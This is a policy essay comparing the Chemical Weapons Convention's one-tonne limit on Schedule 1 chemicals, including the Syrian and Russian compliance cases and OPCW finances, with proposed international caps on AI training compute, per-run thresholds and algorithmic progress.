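Chemicals that leave the main facility also become harder to follow. Suppose the facility ships three kilograms of sarin to a laboratory that tests masks but makes no Schedule 1 chemicals. The facility declares the quantity, the recipient and the purpose. Part VI does not require anyone to declare how much the laboratory later uses, so the OPCW cannot tell from declarations how much of the sarin the country still has. It also cannot tell how much an importer such as Germany has left, although it can see what Germany buys.

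Governments have to fill the gap themselves. Britain requires a licence to make, hold or use Schedule 1 chemicals, and one stated purpose is to keep the country within the one-tonne ceiling. In 2025, 11 organisations received licences for research, medical or pharmaceutical work, and two of them could produce the chemicals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Only one British organisation made a Schedule 1 declaration that year, so the two producers presumably stay below 100 grams. Licence holders report their production and use to the British authority every year, but this count is incomplete because the law exempts some holders from licensing, partly to support medical research.

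The missing laboratories hardly matter for the one-tonne limit. More than 100 of them would have to make their full allowance to add even 10 kilograms, or 1 per cent of a tonne, and more than 10,000 would have to do so to make a secret tonne. The laboratories matter more for safety. One laboratory's yearly allowance comes to about 2,800 doses of 35 milligrams, the median lethal dose at the threshold in the American proposal of 1983. The drafters accepted that risk, which spared many university and hospital chemists the paperwork.

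A government that wanted to exceed the limit in secret would do better to build one hidden plant than to recruit thousands of laboratories. Routine inspections would not find the plant, because they cover only declared sites. The Convention lets a State Party that suspects another of hiding a plant request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to any site. As of October 2025, no State Party had ever requested one, according to the OPCW.

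## Whether the limits have been kept

The Convention has worked best on weapons that countries admitted to having. Inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile by July 2023, according to the OPCW (2023). Caves and Carus (2022) write in *Controlling Chemical Weapons in the New International Order* that during the treaty's first 15 years, no State Party was known to have used chemical weapons and members settled most matters of substance by consensus.

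No State Party is known to have exceeded the one-tonne limit at a declared site. The OPCW reported no such case in its account of 2024. *Chemical weapons and security threats*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the treaty's compliance problems mainly to Syria and Russia, and neither dispute is about quantities at a declared laboratory.

This clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. The OPCW does not publish how much each country makes, and at the request of one of the eight countries that declared stockpiles, it still calls that country only "a State Party". A government could exceed the limit by a few kilograms and correct the mistake with the Secretariat without it ever becoming public. A large breach would be harder to keep quiet, since some governments would be glad to publicise a rival's, but few countries are likely to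 have wanted a tonne anyway.

### Syria

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people and the United States threatened military action. Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the government told the OPCW it had chemical weapons at 26 locations. Inspectors verified the destruction of what it had declared, and by 2016 the programme seemed to be gone.

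Syria's declaration was false, and the OPCW had doubted it since 2014. Over ten years, OPCW staff raised 26 issues with the Syrian government, which amended the declaration 20 times. According to the OPCW, the amendments added a production plant, four research and development facilities, a substantial quantity of munitions, and activities involving six warfare agents that Syria had not mentioned before. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues remained open. One clue was a Schedule 2 chemical that inspectors detected in 2018 at a research centre they visited regularly. Six years later they still could not close the matter.

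Meanwhile the Syrian government went on using chemical weapons, attacking Khan Shaykhun with sarin in April 2017 and Douma with chlorine a year later. One OPCW team establishes whether an attack took place, and since 2018 another has tried to identify the attackers. Assad's government never let the second team into the country, but the team still attributed several attacks to the Syrian armed forces.

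Russia has long accused the OPCW of bias. Its delegate told the Security Council in June 2026 that the organisation had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The OPCW teams' findings from 2024 do not fit that charge well. The teams blamed the Islamic State group for a 2015 mustard attack and found too little evidence to confirm three other alleged attacks.

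The United States responded to the attacks on Khan Shaykhun and Douma with airstrikes (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). In 2021 the States Parties suspended some of Syria's rights in the OPCW, including its vote. Neither the airstrikes nor the suspension led to the discovery of the hidden weapons.

After Assad fled in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in. They visited 19 sites in 2025, 15 of which Syria had never declared. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) concluded that the old government had deliberately not declared many important elements of its programme.

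Assad-era chemical weapons turned up in Syria in May 2026. The Syrian Network for Human Rights counts more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with sarin ingredients, mixing equipment and a stabiliser that investigators had already linked to the Assad government's sarin. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, and some of the bombs matched those dropped on Khan Shaykhun, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. The Syrian authorities have handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents and detained 18 suspects.

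Destruction has barely begun in Syria, which announced on 26 November 2026 that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to Shatta's (2026) report for the state news agency, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration ever to be possible, partly because of Israeli airstrikes.

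The OPCW knew for a decade that Syria's account of its chemical weapons was wrong and said so repeatedly, but it found the weapons only after the government that had hidden them fell.

### The poisonings attributed to Russia

The OPCW certified in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons. Russia had declared no Novichok agents. Sergei Skripal and his daughter survived a Novichok attack in Salisbury the following March, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the nerve agent.

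OPCW laboratories confirmed that Britain had identified the chemical correctly but did not say who had made it. British investigators traced the attack to Russian military intelligence, and a public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised it. Russia denies involvement.

In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. A German military laboratory found a Novichok agent in his samples, and French and Swedish laboratories reached the same finding. The OPCW's tests pointed to a chemical of the same family that was not on Schedule 1. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other countries used the treaty's clarification procedure to put formal questions to Russia, which denied the charge and replied with questions of its own. The Trench's *OPCW* reports that 55 countries issued a joint statement about the poisoning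 at the OPCW's Conference later that year.

Navalny survived but died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European countries accused Russia of murdering him with a lethal chemical weapon, as FDD's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* notes. (FDD is the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington.)

Nobody has publicly located a hidden Russian stock. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* lists the OPCW among those that have accused Russia of keeping one, but in the Salisbury and Navalny cases the OPCW identified only the chemical. Governments used police work and intelligence to link the cases to Russia.

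The war in Ukraine has added a different kind of allegation, that tear gas has been used in combat. In three reports, the OPCW confirmed that grenade and soil samples from the front line contained the tear gas CS, which police may use but the Convention forbids as a method of warfare. Ukraine had asked the OPCW only to identify the chemicals, so the reports do not establish who used them.

### What the violations mean for the one-tonne limit

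A defender of the one-tonne limit could reply that all of this happened outside the declared system. On that view, the limit is sound, and the problems in Syria and Russia were poor detection and weak enforcement.

A tonne of sarin would fill twenty bombs that carry 50 kilograms each, but sarin made for bombs breaks the Convention at any weight. Syria's government was hiding its production, so a limit of half a tonne or five tonnes would have made no difference.

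The reading fits the other cases less well. Attackers used chlorine in Douma, CS in Ukraine and a Novichok agent in Salisbury, and none of these chemicals was in Schedule 1 at the time. The one-tonne limit therefore did not cover them, and even perfect detection of Schedule 1 chemicals would have missed them. These weapons were illegal under the general purpose criterion.

An assassination also takes very little agent, so a government could make enough at a declared laboratory and stay far below the one-tonne limit. Inspectors would have to notice a few missing grams, and a lower national ceiling would hardly help them do that.

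The one-tonne limit also can't be judged entirely apart from its enforcement. It applies to all the Schedule 1 chemicals a country has, including any it hides. If inspectors can count only what governments declare, in practice the rule limits only declared stocks, which achieves much less. A treaty that capped a country's training compute would have the same weakness if a government could run a secret data centre.

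### The inspection that nobody has requested

To deal with hidden plants, the convention allows challenge inspections, which the accused country has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope.

The accused country may get as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive. It can then take up to 108 hours (four and a half days) to let them inside the perimeter they requested, although the inspectors may monitor vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Once they are inside, the country may cover equipment or restrict access to some rooms to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

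There is still no sign that any State Party has requested a challenge inspection. Neither Salisbury nor the attack on Navalny prompted one.

No challenge inspection has taken place, likely for several reasons. The accuser has to name a site, which may reveal how it got its intelligence. The accused country might be able to clean out a small laboratory in four days, and if inspectors find nothing, it can claim to be innocent. It may also retaliate with its own request. Each year without a challenge inspection makes the first one look more hostile.

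Governments also have options short of a challenge inspection. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked Sudan to explain allegations of chemical weapons use, and the countries then began a dialogue under the Executive Council. A challenge inspection was less necessary in Syria because a special Council decision in 2013 already let inspectors visit sites that other governments identified.

The OPCW's Secretariat cannot open a case unless a government asks. The Director-General told the OPCW Conference in 2025 that the Secretariat "has no authority to seize itself of any matter". It still trains for challenge inspections by practising negotiation and collecting evidence.

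A government with a hidden plant must therefore worry that another country will learn where the plant is and be willing to say so in public. This deters it somewhat, because it can never be sure of having more than a few days to empty the plant. But nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a country determined to obstruct it.

### Penalties and money

If inspectors prove a violation, the OPCW can do little directly. Its members may suspend a country's rights, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, and refer grave cases to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Members suspended Syria's voting rights four years after the attack on Khan Shaykhun. Stricker (2025), of FDD, proposed giving Russia 90 days to show it was complying before suspending its rights in the same way. But Russia and its allies in the organisation blocked a condemnation of violations at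 the treaty's 2023 review conference, according to FDD's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

Individual governments can impose sanctions, but they can also lift them for unrelated reasons. The United States lifted its sanctions on Assad's chemical weapons scientists in June 2025 as it normalised relations with the new Syrian government (Koblentz, Earnhardt and Keep, 2026, *Why Did the United States Lift Sanctions on Assad’s Chemical Weapons Scientists?*). Prosecution at home depends on domestic law, and in late 2025, 62 of the 193 States Parties still had only partial legislation, or none, to carry out the Convention.

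The OPCW is also short of money. Its reserve fund covers about five weeks of work at best, and late payments forced it to use up the whole fund in October 2025.

The problem grew much worse in October 2026. Koblentz (2026) warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Stricker (2026) pointed out in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department itself had said the affected agencies directly served US national security. The United States had paid only about 20 per cent of its OPCW dues for 2026, according to *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a summary of a *Washington Post* report by the Russian agency ПРАЙМ.

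Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that by late November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. The US is responsible for about 22 per cent of the dues, so if it still owed four-fifths of its share, it accounted for roughly €15 million of the €21 million gap. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that the OPCW would pause operational activities in December to take stock. Work on destroying Syria's weapons may stop only weeks after it started.

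None of this required the United States to leave the Convention or break the one-tonne rule. One large contributor can weaken inspections for everyone by paying late. A treaty on training compute would face the same risk if one or two rich countries provided most of its budget.

### Two verdicts on the ceiling

Supporters of the ceiling can make a strong case from the arsenals that no longer exist. A country could not openly rebuild one, because any stock above a tonne is illegal whatever reason the government gives. Other countries would not have to prove what the chemicals were for. The country would have to rebuild in secret, which makes it harder to train troops, hire chemists and buy ingredients in bulk. Syria may be an example. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes, and the weapons found in 2026 number in the dozens. Much of what its forces used after 2013 was chlorine, which is far less deadly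 than sarin.

Sceptics can answer that the limit has constrained only countries that were willing to accept it. Assad joined under threat of attack and lied from the first declaration. Four countries remain outside the treaty. The countries that comply gave up weapons that many of their generals no longer valued, and their defence laboratories probably need far less than a tonne. Their compliance is therefore poor evidence that the limit restrains anyone. On this view, countries complied because chemical weapons were banned and had lost military value, and the one-tonne limit made no difference.

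The sceptics are probably right that the number alone has done little to restrain governments, since none is known to have wanted more than a tonne for a lawful purpose and stopped because of the rule. But the supporters are right that a fixed limit makes a large violation easy to recognise once someone finds it. This helps governments agree that a violation has occurred, though it does not help them find it or make them act. A limit on training compute would be tested in a way the one-tonne limit has not yet been, because several countries already want as much computing power as they can get.

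## What a national ceiling on training compute would count

The one-tonne rule limits a weight, which inspectors can check with scales. "Training compute" is less definite. A treaty could limit how much computing goes into a single model, how much a country uses for training in a year, how many chips the country has, or how capable its models become. Each choice would bind different people and need different inspections.

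### Four things a treaty could cap

Each of these quantities has a rough counterpart in the chemical rules. The numbers for AI in this table are only illustrations.

| What the treaty caps | Example | Nearest idea for chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute in one run | No run above 10^24 FLOP | No reaction vessel above 100 litres |
| A country's training compute in a year | No more than 10^25 FLOP | No more than one tonne acquired in a year |
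| Installed chips or data-centre power | No more than 100,000 H100-equivalents | No more than 500 litres of larger vessels at the main plant |
| Capability of the finished model | No model above an agreed test score | The toxicity threshold in the American proposal of 1983 |

A per-run threshold limits the size of each training run but not the number of runs, just as the limit on a single vessel restricts only the size of each batch.

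A national ceiling limits the total training compute a country may use in a set period. It most closely resembles the Convention's yearly limit on acquiring Schedule 1 chemicals, because both add up production over a period, regardless of what happens to the product later. The compute used to train a model would still count if the developer deleted the model.

The limit on stocks is harder to apply to compute, because a computer cannot store FLOP for later use. Training leaves behind a model, but anyone who has the file can copy it with almost no effort, so inspectors would learn little from counting copies.

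Chips and power are equipment, and a limit on equipment restricts only what a country *could* produce. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 10^15 FLOP a second. If chips run at half their top speed, about 630 H100-equivalents would use 10^25 FLOP in a year. A data centre with 100,000 of them would use as much in a little over two days. So a country could keep to a generous limit on chips and still train far more than anyone intended. The limit would also apply to chips used only for inference, and so affect hospitals and programmers who only use finished models.

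A limit on capability comes closest to what people fear. American negotiators had a similar aim in 1983 when they defined the most dangerous chemicals by lethal dose instead of by name. But a chemist can estimate a lethal dose from a tiny sample, long before anyone makes a tonne, whereas an AI developer generally has to train the full model to find out what it can do, though small trial models give some warning.

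### What the existing proposals would cap

In 2023, advocates circulated a draft treaty under the name "global compute cap" that would have banned developing any AI system with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulated systems above 10^21 FLOP. Despite its name, the cap applied to each system rather than to the world's total compute, so a country could have trained as many systems below 10^24 FLOP as it liked.

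The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, has since produced a much more detailed draft. Its purpose is to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with three thresholds:

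- a ban on any training run above 10^24 FLOP;
- a ban on any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, meant for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect;
- compulsory approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP.

Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first have to report its training code, data and estimated compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. The coalition could authorise larger runs for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

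These limits are low by today's standards. GPT-3, at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would have needed approval. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They chose a limit below what the most advanced models already used partly because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model.

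The draft closes some obvious loopholes by defining a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results) and large searches for the best training settings. Chips can do more operations a second with coarser number formats, so the draft counts either the total operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. This rule resembles the chemical rule on how governments should weigh a dilute solution.

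A developer might still try to split a job by post-training an old model with slightly less than 10^23 FLOP, stopping, and starting again. The draft's articles on definitions and training leave unclear whether those runs count together. But each run would need approval, so inspectors could notice the pattern and refuse the next one.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a new AI will be able to do. They chose to limit compute instead because a developer can estimate in advance how many FLOP training will use.

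Another part of the draft is closer to the Convention's yearly acquisition limit. It lets the governing council cap the total number of AI chips that manufacturers produce each year, with room to replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses. The cap is meant to prevent breakout, a quick move from compliance to a dangerous breach before others can respond. But it is optional, counts chips instead of training, and is not divided between countries.

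*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) makes a milder proposal, which uses compute as a trigger for oversight. Developers whose models exceed a compute threshold would have to submit to audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The threshold is not a ceiling, because a developer that passed the audits could go on to a larger run.

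The investor Albert Wenger prefers to limit equipment. In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* (2026), he suggests, without giving a figure, that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centres each may build. He reasons that self-improving AI will need huge additions of capacity, so even a coarse limit would gain time. Large data centres are also visible from space and give off a lot of heat.

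A limit on *additional* gigawatts does not restrict existing data centres. The chemical equivalent would be a rule that bans new vessels but lets a country run its old ones day and night. Wenger may well accept this in return for an agreement that inspectors can check easily. But a country that already has 100,000 H100-equivalents could use about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in a year without adding any power capacity, if it ran them all at half speed and only for training.

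In late November 2026 OpenAI called for limits on capability. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. OpenAI's published scores fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to under 0.8 for its newest models. (The textbook version of perplexity cannot go below 1, so OpenAI is presumably using a different scale, such as an average per character.)

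A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow. The education technologist Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

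Downes has a point, since a limit can't restrain anyone until it has a number. Choosing a measure is a step towards setting that number, but perplexity is a doubtful choice for a treaty. Post-training can teach a model valuable skills without making it better at predicting text, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do.

None of these proposals limits a country's total training FLOP, likely in part because a total is harder to check than a per-run threshold. Inspectors enforcing a per-run threshold can ignore any run that is clearly too small, but to enforce a total they would have to add up those runs too, or exempt them.

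The Convention's exemption for small laboratories barely affects the one-tonne limit, but a similar exemption for training runs below 10^22 FLOP would be much riskier. A thousand runs just under that threshold would total almost 10^25 FLOP, and one large data centre could complete them in a few days, using software to start each run. Drafters would have to limit the combined compute of all exempt runs.

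### What AI writers have taken from the Convention

People who design AI agreements already cite the Convention, often for its institutions. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) uses the OPCW as a case study, alongside nuclear agreements, and describes its inspections and how its members govern it. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls the Convention one of the most effective arms control agreements but notes that even it has exceptions and violators.

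The MIRI draft borrows more specific parts:

- The Convention's declared weapons plants are a precedent for declaring data centres.
- The American law that put the Convention into effect in 1998 is a precedent for binding private companies.
- The ban on transferring chemical weapons is a precedent for restricting sales of AI chips to countries outside the agreement.
- The Convention gives a country ten days to answer a request for clarification. The draft shortens this to five, because software can spread so quickly.

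The draft also borrows the Convention's challenge inspections, but makes them easier to block. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. Under the draft, a council that at first consists only of the United States and China must approve each inspection by consensus, so either could block a visit to its own data centres. The draft also limits each country to 20 challenge inspections a year. To compensate, the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort with their own intelligence services. This may be the only arrangement the two governments would accept, but it drops the rule that makes a chemical inspection hardest for an accused country to avoid.

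For numerical limits, Scher and colleagues turn to other treaties, namely the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty and the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The test treaty works like a per-run threshold, because it limited the size of each explosion but not how many tests either country could run. START limited totals, allowing each side no more than 6,000 deployed warheads.

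The draft limits individual training runs, so its choice of precedents makes sense. The one-tonne rule would have been an awkward example because it is meant to limit a country's total amount of Schedule 1 chemicals.

In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher cites the chemical and biological weapons conventions and the treaty that protects the ozone layer as evidence that similar agreements exist. He warns against concluding from them that a halt to superintelligence would be routine.

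### Ten smaller runs or one large one

A training programme can be legal under a treaty that sets a national ceiling of 10^25 FLOP a year but illegal under one that sets a per-run threshold of 10^24 FLOP, or the reverse.

| What a country does in a year | Total FLOP | Ceiling of 10^25 a year | Threshold of 10^24 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten runs of 10^24 | 10^25 | Legal | Legal |
| One run of 10^25 | 10^25 | Legal | Illegal |
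| Fifty runs of 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 | Illegal | Legal |
| One run of 5 × 10^24 and 1,000 experiments of 10^21 | 6 × 10^24 | Legal | Illegal |

An army's capacity for chemical attack depends on the total amount of agent it holds, and each further tonne adds to that capacity. An army with ten tonnes of sarin can attack more places, or the same place for longer, than an army with one. It makes little difference whether the ten tonnes came from one batch or a hundred, because the army can store them in the same depot and load them into the same kind of bomb.

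Training runs do not add up the way quantities of a chemical do. Ten models that each took 10^24 FLOP to train have roughly the same ability as each other, not the ability of one model that took 10^25. A country that wanted ten of them could have trained one and copied it. If greater ability is what makes a model dangerous, the largest run matters more than the sum, and a national ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would still let a country use its whole allowance on a single run, which is the most worrying case.

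There are partial exceptions, because several models can be used together and developers can train one model on another's answers. But neither method reliably makes ten training runs equivalent to one run that is ten times larger.

Supporters of a total can fairly reply that a large run depends on many smaller ones. Developers test data, model designs and training settings in experiments before an expensive run, and some of their full-sized attempts fail. A per-run threshold does not limit how much of this they do. With 100,000 H100-equivalents running at half speed, a country could do more than 150,000 runs of just under 10^22 FLOP in a year, and the MIRI draft would not require approval for any of them.

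Scher and colleagues recognise that better methods could let a legal training run produce a far more capable model. They propose banning research that would significantly advance general-purpose AI, and checking compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. A national ceiling would slow some of the same research by limiting the compute available for experiments, without requiring anyone to decide which ideas scientists may pursue. It would be less thorough than a ban, since a good idea may need very little compute to test, but many governments would find it easier to count FLOP than to police research.

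Repeated attempts also matter if luck plays a part. Suppose that each run of a certain size has a 2 per cent chance of producing a model with some dangerous ability, and that the runs are independent. (The figure is invented.) The chance that at least one of *n* runs does so is:

1 − 0.98^*n*

If each training run of a given size had an independent 2 per cent chance of producing a particular dangerous ability, the chance that at least one run would produce it is about 18 per cent for ten runs and 64 per cent for fifty. A ceiling that allows only ten runs of that size therefore reduces the risk, even though it doesn't make any one run safer. In practice the runs would not be independent, because developers learn from each attempt and copy what works. If they were seeking the ability, this would make later runs more likely to produce it and a limit on the number of runs more useful.

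A treaty could limit both the size of each training run and a country's total compute. The Washington Naval Treaty did this with battleships. It limited each new ship to 35,000 tons and each navy's total to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. Together, these limits stopped a race to build bigger battleships and more of them. For AI, a limit of 10^24 FLOP a run and 10^25 FLOP a year would allow ten of the largest runs a year, or fewer if the country wanted to leave compute for experiments.

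If drafters could choose only one limit, the per-run threshold would probably do more to prevent a dangerous model. A cap on total compute would be a useful addition, mainly because it would slow experiments.

### Saving up and pooling

A yearly ceiling does not limit the largest training run to one year's allowance, because a developer can stop training on 31 December, save the parameters and continue on 1 January. With a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP a year, a country could put 3 × 10^25 FLOP into one model over three years without breaking the rule.

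For chemicals, the limit on stocks prevents this. An AI treaty could get the same effect by limiting the total compute that anyone has ever used on a model's parameters. This counterpart to the stock limit would apply to each model instead of to the country, and it amounts to a per-run threshold with a strict definition of "run".

Countries could also combine their allowances. If ten countries may each use 10^25 FLOP a year, they could link their data centres or take turns training one model, each using its full allowance before sending the model to the next. The model would then have been trained with 10^26 FLOP without any country exceeding its ceiling.

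The Convention lets allies make a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals each, but it makes combining them difficult because a transfer counts towards both countries' yearly limits. A treaty on compute could copy this by counting the training already in an imported model towards the importing country's limit. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP a year, a country that imported a model trained with that much compute would have no allowance left for the year.

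Counting imported training against a country's ceiling works for secret models but badly for public ones. Developers have released many large models for anyone to download, and it would be unreasonable to hold a country in breach because a student downloaded one. Drafters could count imported training only when someone in the country trains the model further. Even then, if someone fine-tuned a large public model for a local language, the model's original training might use up the whole national allowance. The MIRI draft takes a simpler approach to existing models, allowing anyone to use them but limiting how much further training they may receive.

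If a French company trains a model on rented computers in Norway, the treaty must count the run against the ceiling of France, Norway or both. Counting it where the chips are is easiest to inspect, but a rich company could then spread its runs across ten countries and use ten allowances. If runs count against the company's home country, the company could avoid the limit by setting up foreign subsidiaries. The chemical precedent suggests counting the run against both countries, which would make it harder to pool allowances. However, a country that hosts many data centres for foreigners would soon have no allowance left for its own runs.

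Countries may also pool compute for reasons other than evasion. Small countries may want a shared model that none of them could train alone, and the members of the European Union would have an obvious reason to work together. If every country had the same ceiling, the Union's 27 members could jointly use 27 times as much compute as the United States. The Convention similarly allows those 27 countries to hold 27 tonnes of Schedule 1 chemicals between them, but nobody minds because they have no use for so much. The United States and China would surely object to the same arrangement for compute.

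A threshold that applied to each model, whoever trained it, would make pooling much less important. Ten countries that combined their chips could finish training a model sooner, but they would not be allowed to use more compute on it than any one of them could alone. This is another reason to doubt that limits on training compute should rely mainly on a national total.

### The argument for copying the one-tonne rule

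The case for a national ceiling modelled on the one-tonne rule depends on four premises:

1. The unit tracks danger over time, so that a given amount of training compute means roughly the same in ten years as it does now.
2. A total is the right thing to cap.
3. Countries can accept the limit.
4. Countries can confine production to known places where others can observe it.

The Convention comes closest to meeting all four conditions. A tonne of sarin is as deadly today as it was in 1997. Armies need chemical weapons in quantity, few governments wanted a tonne for a lawful purpose, and each country makes most of its Schedule 1 chemicals at one declared plant. The Convention's main weakness is hidden production, as Syria showed.

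The premise that a total is the right thing to cap is only partly true for AI. A cap on total training compute would limit experiments and repeated attempts, but it would not by itself prevent the largest runs, and countries could get around it by saving up or pooling their allowances. Someone who accepts the other three premises could still reasonably prefer a per-run threshold.

The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Wenger thinks AI companies would benefit too, because each is spending heavily to keep up with the others and none can slow down alone. OpenAI similarly says its own pause in September 2026 came at "a real competitive cost", according to Constantin.

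Countries might not agree to a limit even if all of them would gain from it. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The Convention is consistent with this finding, because the countries that gave up chemical weapons had other weapons to rely on, including nuclear weapons in several cases. More capable AI has no obvious substitute. The paper therefore recommends reconsidering an international monopoly, which many scholars and officials favoured for nuclear technology in the 1940s. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than a set of national limits, but countries might have to give up some sovereignty.

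In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. The largest data centres are easier to find than a room with a few reaction vessels. But a national ceiling would also require inspectors to know how much of the chips' work was training, which they could not learn just by finding the data centre.

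## Whether a fixed number keeps its meaning as technology improves

Developers keep finding ways to get a more capable model from the same number of FLOP, so a national ceiling that stays at one figure permits more capable models every year. The case for a ceiling assumes that a given amount of training compute keeps its meaning over time, as a tonne of sarin does, and these improvements undermine that assumption.

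Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes to reach a level of ability that an earlier model reached. If one model needed 10^24 FLOP to pass an exam and another passes it two years later with 10^23, the requirement has fallen tenfold, or about 3.2-fold a year.

### The arithmetic at threefold a year

Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft treaty, assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. They take the figure from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. That study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). This works out at 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. At a round threefold:

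compute needed after *t* years = compute needed now ÷ 3^*t*

Over five years, the compute needed for a given result would fall by a factor of 243, so a run of 10^24 FLOP, the largest the draft allows, would then do what takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimated that the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP. A developer could therefore obey the limit and still train a model roughly as capable as the most advanced ones of early 2026.

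To hold capability constant, the limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years. After about 4.2 years it would pass below 10^22 FLOP, the size under which the draft requires no permission for a run. By then a developer could match today's forbidden models without telling anyone. A national ceiling would have to fall at the same rate, from 10^25 FLOP a year to about 4 × 10^22.

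The amount of equipment that inspectors can safely ignore also shrinks. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, but with threefold progress each year, that allowance would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

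Better chips make each FLOP cheaper without changing the FLOP count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates this improvement at about 1.3-fold a year. Together with threefold annual algorithmic progress, it cuts the cost of a given capability 3.9-fold a year, so a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $110,000 in five years.

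### Newer estimates are mostly higher

The 2024 study mostly predates the recent boom and leaves out post-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of ability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with the least compute so far. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgement. The author expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

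*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made similar direct comparisons and found yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, but called the method "quite unreliable". Its main method, a statistical model, gives about 6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. That article, an informal piece from a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Other recent estimates are lower than that best guess. The *International AI Safety Report* gives 2-fold to 6-fold, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses an efficiency doubling time of 4.5 months, or about 6.3-fold a year.

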